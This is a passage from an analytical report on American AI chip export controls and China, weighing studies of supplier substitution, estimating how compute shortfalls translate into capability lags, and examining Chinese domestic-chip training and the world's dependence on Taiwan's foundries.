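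Huang's supporters can answer that Beijing distrusts American supply because Washington has cut it off so often. Castro notes that Chinese agencies and industry associations have opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its rules. Their explanation of the distrust is plausible, and the H200 episode cannot refute it. The episode came after years of controls, so it doesn't show what Beijing would have done if Washington had never imposed them.

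The H200 case is better evidence about what would happen if Washington relaxed the controls now. Whatever caused Beijing's distrust, permission to buy the H200 did not remove it. Someone can therefore believe the 2022 controls were a mistake and still doubt that selling chips in 2027 would make China dependent again.

### Comparing firms that the rules hit with firms they missed

Economists can estimate part of what would have happened without a rule by looking at cases the rule did not cover, as in the studies of Napoleon's blockade and the First World War. Suppose firms under a new restriction go from two new Chinese suppliers a year to four, while similar unrestricted firms go from two to three. Economists would then attribute one of the two extra suppliers to the restriction and the other to whatever affected both groups.

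*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a database of supplier relationships. It compared Chinese firms on American export control lists with firms that were not on them, from three years before the listing to three years after. Listed firms formed about 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than the comparison would predict. The Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter, while the total number of suppliers hardly changed.

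Some of the replacement supply came from companies in countries allied with the United States. Those that already sold to the listed firms saw their revenue rise by about 14% to 17%. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese firms until the Dutch government restricted its exports too. Those sales bypassed the American controls without making China self-sufficient.

This is good evidence that listing a firm changes where it buys, but weaker evidence about the quality of what it gets, because the database does not record whether a new supplier's product is as good as the old supplier's. The results for the Chinese firms also rest on only 211 yearly observations of listed firms, and the data end in September 2023, too early to show much about the nationwide chip controls. American officials did not choose firms at random, though the listed firms' supplier relationships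 were not already diverging from other firms' before the listing.

A more basic limit is that the method removes anything that affected all Chinese firms equally, including Made in China 2025. The study can therefore show that listing had an effect on top of Beijing's policy, but not how much that policy would have achieved alone. If unlisted firms also switched suppliers because they feared being listed next, the true effect of the controls was larger than the estimate.

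Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, made a more closely matched comparison. They studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses, comparing Chinese firms affected by the rule with firms whose goods it narrowly left out. The affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3% relative to the others. Patenting in technologies related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1%.

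Officials drew the line between similar goods, so the two groups probably had similar prospects, and it is reasonable to conclude that the rule caused the extra research. But more patents don't necessarily mean more products, and Chinese firms in 2007 could still buy most foreign technology. The study also shows that controls already existed when Beijing started its chip fund in 2014.

Restrictions can reduce invention too. Chinese firms that had worked with American inventors produced fewer patents after the US government put them on the Entity List, though the drop was smaller for firms that already held many patents. Firms seem to invent more when they lose access to a product, but losing collaborators makes inventing harder, much as it did for scientists after 1914.

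Huang's side also worries about American chipmakers. ITIF (2025) argues that lost Chinese sales could shrink the research budgets that keep them ahead. Crosignani and colleagues confirm that American suppliers lost sales. Suppliers of newly listed firms also ended more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers, and formed about 40% fewer new ones. (The study's text gives 60% to 68%, but its coefficients imply 38% to 41%.) Over the next three years, the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries. Their revenue fell by more than 8%, and the 156 suppliers in the stock-market analysis lost about $130 billion in market value.

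Research budgets held up better. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries and grouped them by what managers told investors about the controls. In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies raised research spending by 68% over the previous two years, while unaffected companies raised theirs by 27%. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, both groups had raised research spending by about 30%.

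The controls probably did not cause the faster growth, because the companies they affected were the ones selling into the AI boom, as CSIS acknowledges. The sample also includes only companies in a leading stock index in September 2024, so it leaves out any that had dropped out by then. The figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that controls had already left American chipmakers short of research money. They cannot show whether the controls helped Huawei grow, because the sample contains no Chinese companies.

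### Chinese developers and open models

If controls make foreign technology less reliable, developers may turn to software that nobody can withdraw. Jin and colleagues looked for this on GitHub, where programmers share code in collections called repositories. Programmers often make their own copy of a repository, called a fork, to work on the code. Jin and colleagues counted forks of repositories for large language models in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

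Forks by developers classed as Chinese rose by 0.143 per repository per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven repositories, compared with a rise of 0.012 for developers classed as American. The difference was largest around the rules that directly restricted advanced computing power.

The labels "Chinese" and "American" are rough, because Jin and colleagues inferred them from the time of day. They counted every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so unless they converted them, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The larger increase may therefore partly reflect people outside China.

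The timing does not prove that the policies caused the increase, either. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chip factories. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and a popular new model could have led to a burst of forks by itself. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model repositories with others, which helps to rule out a general rise in GitHub activity as the cause, but not the effect of AI news. They describe their results as an association.

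Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022, China's output of papers on saving computing power and memory grew relative to America's, as one would expect if scarcity directs invention. But they compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research, so general growth in Chinese AI research would produce some of this pattern. Neither result shows that China needs fewer foreign chips, since a developer can copy an open model and run it on rented Nvidia processors.

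### Less computing power now, more later

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access to the best technology in the short term but speed up its push for self-sufficiency. To see how long the first effect can outweigh the second, suppose that, with continued trade, a country imports 4 units of computing power a year and makes 1 unit itself, and that home production grows by 20% a year. If trade is cut off, only 1 unit a year is smuggled in, but home production grows by 50% a year.

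| Years after the cut-off | Supply that year, with trade | Supply that year, with cut-off | Total so far, with trade | Total so far, with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 27.4 | 18.2 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 40.9 | 39.2 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 18.1 | 48.5 | 57.3 |

For the first four years, the country has less computing power than it would have had with trade, as Amodei expects. From the fifth year on, it has more, as Castro fears. Both could be right about China, Amodei for the late 2020s and Castro for the 2030s.

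The example leaves out that foreign chips keep improving. If imports and leakage both grow by 40% a year in computing power, the excluded country needs about 17 years instead of four to match the yearly supply it would have had with trade. And if home production would have grown by 50% a year under continued trade, because Beijing would have paid for it anyway, the cut-off never backfires, since the country loses imports without gaining any extra home production.

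A cut-off could also slow domestic production. A ban on processors gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines helps Chinese toolmakers but makes it harder for SMIC to supply those customers. Washington has restricted both, so Huawei's growth since 2022 reflects some effects that helped it and others that held it back. Selling processors while withholding machines would probably have very different results from doing the reverse.

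Through 2028, the loss of foreign chips almost certainly matters more than any extra Chinese production, because new factories and machines take years to build. For the mid-2030s, the answer depends on how much the controls speed up the growth of Chinese production, which none of these studies measures.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

What Chinese companies buy when they are free to choose would show whether they still want American chips. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is a workstation chip that complies with the export rules and is less powerful than Nvidia's data-centre processors. The orders suggest that four years of controls had not ended Chinese demand for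 Nvidia's products.

But these orders are probably inflated. A source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they requested, and a buyer who expects a tenth of an order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs. Huawei's chips were scarce too, and when a company buys whatever it can get, its purchases don't show which chip it prefers. The price of H200 servers in mainland China roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, according to AsiaOne, but this is equally ambiguous because it reflects both demand for Nvidia's chips and a general shortage.

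A better test would be which chips Chinese companies buy when both Nvidia's and Huawei's are in stock and officials aren't pressuring them. If they chose Nvidia, sales could still keep them dependent, and Huawei's market would be relying on Beijing's import limits. If they chose Huawei, the dependence would already be over. Buyers in third countries might show this sooner, because Beijing cannot tell them what to buy.

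To find out what caused the substitution, one could compare products that the US government restricted with similar ones that it did not, since China's industrial policy covers both. If Chinese suppliers gained market share much faster in the restricted products, the controls probably caused the difference. Equal gains in both groups would make industrial policy the more likely cause. The products would need to be closely matched, as Liu and colleagues' were, because the US government tends to restrict the ones that are hardest to replace.

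The November 2026 rule on rented computing power is another case to watch. Leading Chinese model developers have indicated that they will adopt chips from Huawei and Alibaba faster because of it, according to a brokerage report cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Shares in Chinese suppliers of packaging, memory and chipmaking equipment surged at the end of the month. Investors evidently expect the restrictions to bring these companies more business, but share prices can also rise on a forecast of extra production that Huawei would have achieved anyway. Comparing Huawei's deliveries in 2027 and 2028 with the production plans it made before November would give better evidence of the rule's effect.

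## Converting lost chips into lost AI capability

A government that cuts off chips usually cares more about the models developers train and run on them than about the chips themselves. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. But a model's ability grows much more slowly than the computing power used to train it, so a developer with a 25th of a rival's computing power will not end up with a model 25 times worse.

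*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, then compares small and large versions of Meta's Llama models that shared the same data and methods. Each doubling of training computing power added roughly the same number of points. On the paper's central estimate, a 25-fold cut lowers the score by about 0.54 points, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, so a 25-fold shortfall would set a developer back by about a year.

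A year can still make a large difference in what a model can do. A model's score on the scale predicts fairly well how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a person would need. A model that scores 0.54 points higher can complete tasks about seven times as long. If the leader's model can finish a job that takes a person seven hours, the follower's can finish one that takes a person about one hour.

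### From a shortage to a delay

A simple formula gives the lag for other shortages. Developers keep making algorithmic progress, finding better training methods and data that let them reach the same ability with less computing power. Suppose this progress cuts the computing power needed by a factor *a* each year, while the leader's computing power grows by a factor *g*. The two gains multiply, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed for hardware and algorithms in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. If *a* is 6 and *g* is 4, the leader can do this year what would have taken 24 times its computing power last year.

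Now suppose a follower uses the same methods with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power. It is as far behind as the time the leader took to improve *k*-fold:

lag in years = ln *k* ÷ ln(*a* × *g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With *k* = 25, *a* = 6 and *g* = 4, the lag is 3.22 ÷ 3.18, or about one year. If neither side's computing power grows, *g* is 1 and only better methods move the frontier, so the lag is about 1.8 years.

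The 6 is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The 4 is an assumption, but it is reasonable for the period they studied, since their figures imply that the leaders' training computing power grew about 4.5-fold a year.

Estimates of *a* vary widely. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, and a second method gave them a central estimate of 9. With *g* at 4, the lag is 2.3 years if *a* is 1 and seven months if *a* is 50.

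*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the American AI research institute MIRI, measured how fast the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell after a model first reached that level, which is closer to a follower's position. It fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method, and the author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. These figures may be too high for a follower of the best American developers. If the first model to reach a level wasted a lot of computing power, the next ones look very efficient by comparison.

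*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a much lower figure. Patel and Han ran small experiments combining public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, they come to about 1.9-fold a year. The experiments covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. With *a* at 1.9 and *g* at 4, a 25-fold shortfall means a lag of about 19 months.

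The table gives the lag in years for different shortages. The 3-fold column uses an older estimate for pretraining that MIRI cites.

| Leader's advantage in computing power | *a* = 3, *g* = 4 | *a* = 6, *g* = 4 | *a* = 20, *g* = 4 | *a* = 6, *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 25 times | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

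Making the shortage four times worse, from 25-fold to 100-fold, adds only about five months to the follower's lag on the central assumptions. This supports Huang's side, since even a severe chip shortage seems to delay a follower by months or a year or two, not decades. But the lag in months also shrinks when the frontier moves faster, without the follower's model getting any closer in ability. Both the lag and the gap in ability therefore matter to anyone worried about what the leader can do with a better model.

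### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the follower has the same methods as the leader, devotes the same share of its computing power to training, and owns chips in the same proportion as this year's output.

The last of these was clearly wrong for China in 2026. By ChinaTalk's estimate, leaked foreign supply provided about 68% of the country's AI computing power early that year, so Chinese developers had far more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. If they had a tenth as much as their American rivals, the lag would be about nine months instead of a year. The 25-fold figure better describes where China would be heading if leakage stopped and its old foreign chips wore out.

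The national total can also understate the gap between leading companies, because no single company trains a model on all of a country's chips. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and many others share China's small supply, so the best-equipped of them may be further behind its American counterpart than the totals imply.

The share of computing power that goes to training is harder to check, because companies seldom disclose it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power among three things the company thinks the public should be able to track. A follower that devoted twice as large a share of its computing power to training as the leader did would cut its lag by two to three months, but have less left to serve customers.

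Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in a small training run as in a large one, but they did not have enough data to test this. If some methods save computing power mainly in very large runs, a follower with fewer chips benefits less from them, even when it knows exactly how they work.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. A seven-month lag corresponds to a sixfold difference in computing power under the formula. That difference is plausible for China, which was still getting most of its computing power from abroad, though distillation and other help from American models probably also shortened the lag.

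The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. Since January, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of ability. The frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. Progress at the frontier has probably sped up, which would make the gap look smaller in months than in points.

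The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the method, because companies release models at intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that matching a Chinese model with the next American model above it gives a different answer from matching it with the next one below. The author prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines.

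Press reports more often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% and called that the lowest on record. But Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in April, so the indexes evidently measure different things. The percentage gap also shrinks as tests get easier for all models. If one model scores 98% and another 95%, the difference is about 3%, but the weaker model makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

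Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much a model's measured capability can depend on the test. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Moonshot compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable, while a joint American and British test put it far behind the best American models at hacking.

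Its successor, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on 8 December that the October model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, a lag of about four months. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

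This bears on whether China will be able to run a million copies of a model as capable as Mythos Preview by the end of 2028. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 more generally, a Chinese company, Moonshot, has already trained such a model, and China still needs to find the chips to run the copies. But Moonshot had plenty of foreign help. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarising an article in The Information, reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these chips were vital for training Kimi K3.

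### Will the gap widen?

Several reports in late November predicted that Chinese AI models would fall behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag at up to nine months and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Tao mentions a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027.

The nine-month figure probably comes from DeepSeek. According to Parekh, DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that the gap could grow from the current three to six months to nine months if they could no longer distil American models at all. The estimate predates Washington's November restrictions on renting chips abroad, so it may not include their effect.

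The formula suggests that the rental rule alone would at first have a modest effect on China as a whole. Rented chips make up about 36% of China's AI computing power, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Losing all of them would leave 64% and add less than two months to the lag when *a* is 6 and *g* is 4. A company that lost four-fifths of its computing power would fall another six months behind. Moonshot may be in that position, and it has already dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

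The effect would grow over time. If American computing power quadruples each year and a Chinese developer's stays flat, the lag increases by about five months a year. A measurement in early 2027 could therefore show hardly any change even if the rule mattered a great deal by 2029.

### Training on Chinese chips

Developers who lose access to Nvidia's chips can train on Chinese ones, and several have. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026), a South Korean report that draws on the state-run Global Times, describes three cases. Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, finished training LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. In early December, the state-owned operator China Telecom released Xing 4.1 Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters. The company used 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and Chinese software for everything from pretraining to running the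 finished model. ByteDance has finished pretraining a model called Seed-OSS on Chinese chips.

China Telecom's engineers adapted the model's structure and the training system to the chips, and raised the amount of training done per hour by 15% to 30%. That gain is small compared with a 25-fold shortage. Other developers now have less to rewrite when they move a model between chips, because FlagOS, an operating system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 AI chips from 21 manufacturers.

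These cases show that developers can train a large model without Nvidia chips. They don't show that the resulting models are as good as those trained on Nvidia chips, because parameter and chip counts reveal little about a model's ability. The chips also aren't entirely Chinese. The 910C depends on the stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI described, so China Telecom's model doesn't prove that China could train another one after the stockpile runs out.

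A rough calculation gives the time such clusters would need for a large training run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, often far fewer. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that the 910C uses, and Epoch AI counts a 910C as 0.8 of an H100. If the chips achieve 30% of their peak speed, China Telecom's cluster would need about 20 months for 10²⁶ operations. Nobody has said exactly which accelerators Meituan used, but if each was worth half an H100, its 50,000 would need about five months at the same 30%.

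A large cluster of Chinese chips could probably handle a training run as big as those used for many of the Claude models of 2026. Whether the model would be as good depends on what the developer knows about data and methods, and on how many experiments it could run beforehand.

### Why it is cheaper to follow

A follower can skip much of that earlier work. It can read papers that describe successful methods, and it can download an open-weight model, study its design and train it further.

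The follower can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It sends the stronger model a large number of problems and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The leader may have needed reinforcement learning, with huge numbers of failed attempts, to get a model that could solve those problems, while the follower can train directly on worked solutions. But somebody has to build the stronger model first, so distillation can shorten the follower's lag but can't easily remove it.

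Parekh reports that the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say that the companies' latest models put a statistical fingerprint into their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Chinese developers can still pay people to write training data, but this costs more than distillation.

The companies are guarding their methods as well. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

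Open weights are the hardest source for Washington to cut off, because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones themselves. Open weights help a weaker Chinese developer catch up with a stronger one, but they don't reveal what the leading American developers know.

The formula can roughly estimate how much secrecy would add to the lag. If the leader's methods reach the follower a year late, the lag grows by ln *a* ÷ ln(*a* × *g*), or about seven months when *a* is 6 and *g* is 4. If none of the leader's methods reach the follower, and the follower's own methods improve threefold a year while the leader's improve sixfold, the lag keeps growing by two or three months every year.

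The second case is probably too pessimistic for China, which has a large share of the world's AI researchers and whose companies learn from each other's published models. But it shows why losing access to both chips and knowledge does more harm than the formula suggests for chips alone. The developers closest to the frontier would probably lose the most, as did the scientists whom the First World War cut off from the best foreign research.

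### Costs that test scores hide

The seven-month average compares models that the public can use. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company was using a stronger model internally. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, while the best released Claude model scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gain between Anthropic's June and August releases, so the internal model was probably at least two months ahead. A comparison of public models may understate the American lead, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

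Scarce computing power also limits how many ideas a developer can test. Suppose that testing one idea properly takes 1% of the computing power the leader has for research each year. The leader can then test 100 ideas a year, and a follower with a 25th of that computing power can test four. The follower can run smaller tests or wait to see which ideas the leader adopts, but the results of small tests sometimes don't hold for large models, and waiting delays its releases. The formula misses this effect because it assumes that algorithmic progress arrives each year however many chips a developer has, when developers need chips to produce it.

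Anthropic reports that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If so, a developer with more chips can run more of these systems to find better methods for the next model. A chip shortage could therefore also slow a country's progress on methods, and the country would fall behind faster than the table indicates.

It is much harder to make up for missing chips when running a finished model than when training one. A 25-fold shortage might delay training by a year, but a developer with a 25th of the chips can run only about a 25th as many copies of the same model. ChinaTalk estimated that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. Running a million copies of a Mythos-class model would leave at most 2.8 for each copy, even if China used none for training or other services. More efficient models would let China run more copies, but American companies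 could use them too.

Chinese developers have an alternative strategy, which is to make practical AI models affordable for widespread use. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang told Tao that China could match or beat the United States at this, even if the gap between the two countries' best models lasted. The open-source software vLLM Ascend already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Most businesses may want cheap, adequate models, but these are less useful to a government that wants the best hacking model or the most AI researchers working at once.

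### What the developers say about their own constraints

Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese start-up MiniMax, said in Shanghai on 6 December 2026 that a shortage of computing power had been the greatest constraint on developing the company's M4 model. He gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100 and said that MiniMax had redesigned everything from the model's structure to the hardware to save computing power.

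Yan's statement is good evidence that computing power was limiting MiniMax at the end of 2026. It fits with other evidence, such as the year-long waits for Chinese processors and the price that Chinese buyers pay for Nvidia's. A founder might still blame a chip shortage to excuse a disappointing product, or in the hope that officials will allocate more chips to his company. Salesmanship is an unlikely motive because Yan gave his own model a low score, though that could also prepare customers for a better M5. Even if his statement is accurate, we can't tell from it how much better M4 would have been with twice as much computing power.

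The most important statement on the American side is Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's summary, he argues that rapid algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in what models can do. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, quotes him as writing that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute".

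Even the loss leaves out much of what determines a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but o3 scored higher on the index, 149 to 137, because OpenAI had trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

This seems to support Huang, who has long held that most advances in AI come from better algorithms. If a frontier model needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a Chinese company with 50,000 domestic chips has enough computing power for the final training run. But Kaplan added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The operation count for a single run excludes the experiments through which Anthropic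 learned to make that run so efficient.

Kaplan has reasons to stress the small size of these runs. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a legal threshold for frontier models, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a lower one. Still, he was disclosing facts about his own company's models, and he would know the size of their training runs. The claim about what will be possible in future is a forecast and deserves less weight.

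If he is right, a chip cut-off hurts China more by slowing its search for better methods than by preventing any particular training run. How much that matters depends on whether American companies can keep their own methods secret. Until it leaks, a method that needs a tenth of the computing power helps the leader as much as having ten times the chips.

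## Judging the loss of a supplier that everyone uses

American chip controls hold China back while developers in the United States carry on, so Chinese companies can still learn from the leaders and buy or rent some of their chips. If a war or blockade stopped Taiwan's foundries, the leaders would also lose most of their new processors. Nobody else would have better ones to sell, and progress at the frontier might slow.

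An invasion could stop a chip factory even if no attack hit it. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company's factories could not run after an invasion because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for chemicals, spare parts and software. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* adds that employees or soldiers on either side might sabotage the machines, and that suppliers could disable them remotely. China might also get some factories working and keep the chips. In any of these cases, American AI companies would have to rely on factories elsewhere.

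### How much capacity lies outside Taiwan

About 90% of the most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan's lead is smaller in the OECD's *The chip landscape* because it includes processes that are a decade old. In September 2025, Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month for logic chips below 20 nanometres, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. (The OECD counts in 8-inch wafers, so a modern 12-inch wafer counts as about 2.25.) Stimson's figure is the better guide to who can make AI processors now, but the OECD's figures show that many people outside Taiwan know how to run a fairly modern factory.

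The American share of advanced chip capacity is growing. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites an older TrendForce forecast that predicted a rise from 12% to 17% in 2027. A newer forecast, cited by SemiMedia, puts the share at about 28% by 2030. If companies finish every factory in the OECD's data, American capacity will rise from 54% of Taiwan's to 72%, even though Taiwan is expanding too. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, but Taiwan says it can't move 40% of its capacity.

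Most of the new American capacity belongs to TSMC itself. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, for 12 chip and packaging plants (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). The dates below come mainly from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), Wang's *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (2026), and Tom's Hardware.

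| Factory | Process | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | Building complete, volume production due in late 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third | 2 nm and A16, a newer process | First machines due in September 2027, volume production by 2030 |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth | Not stated | Site preparation had begun by July |
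| TSMC Arizona, fifth | Not stated | Construction began on 4 December, no production date |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm | Trial runs possible in December, commercial production due in 2027 |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A, Intel's rival to 2 nm | Working since October 2025, can start over 10,000 wafers a week |

Hardly any of this capacity is spare. Customers have reportedly booked all the output of TSMC's first four Arizona factories, only one of which is making chips (TrendForce, 2026, *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2*). Samsung's Texas factory is also reportedly fully booked (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins*). Kang Seok-chae, a Samsung executive, told investors in October that demand for the company's processes at 8 nanometres and below would far exceed capacity in 2027 (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100%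 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*). Samsung is also much smaller than TSMC, with 5.9% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reports. Intel uses Fab 52 for its own processors.

### Taking capacity from phones

AI companies could still get wafers from a factory with a full order book, but they would have to take them from other customers. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic dies in 2025. If the world had lost 90% of its supply, the remaining 10% would almost have covered that year's AI chips. Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from TSMC's Arizona factory in 2026, would be among the customers that lost supply.

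Whether AI companies could outbid Apple depends partly on money, and a government at war might decide who gets the chips. One large factory could make the dies for a large share of AI processors. TSMC says its Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands of semiconductor wafers per month". A wafer holds roughly 60 of the largest dies. If AI designers get 20,000 wafers a month, 70% of the dies work and each processor needs two, they would have enough for about 5 million processors a year, compared with Nvidia's expected output of 5.9 million in 2026.

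But those dies would be useless without packaging. In early 2026, Arizona's Blackwell dies still had to go to Taiwan to be assembled into finished processors, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026 and has not announced when it will open. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) puts the company's target for CoWoS packaging at 125,000 wafers a month, so a new plant that handled 10,000 would replace 8% of that. Packaging would therefore probably limit AI chip production in the first years after a war, as it did in 2025, but to a far lower level.

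Memory makers would also compete for capacity at the remaining logic factories, because the newest HBM stacks sit on a logic die. Samsung makes these dies on its own 4-nanometre process. One writer in an online discussion of Taiwan's importance argued that Samsung's and Intel's factories also depend on Taiwanese inputs and would need years to replace them. If so, less capacity would survive than the table shows.

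### Redesigning chips, building factories and moving engineers

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included moving Nvidia's designs to Samsung among the steps for replacing TSMC. Not every chip still needs that step. TSMC's Arizona factory already makes Blackwell dies on the process Nvidia designed them for, and Samsung already makes AI chips for large American customers. Nvidia and those customers could order more of the same designs if they could get the wafers. A chip made only in TSMC's Taiwanese factories would still need a new design, new masks and months of debugging.

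Building factories takes longer. TSMC's first Arizona plant needed nearly five years from the start of construction to production, compared with about two in Taiwan, partly because of labour problems and rising costs, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona plant in 2025 and expects volume production in the second half of 2027. After the machines arrive, qualifying the production lines can take up to a year, and longer for the most advanced chips, which require more than 1,000 steps (EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*).

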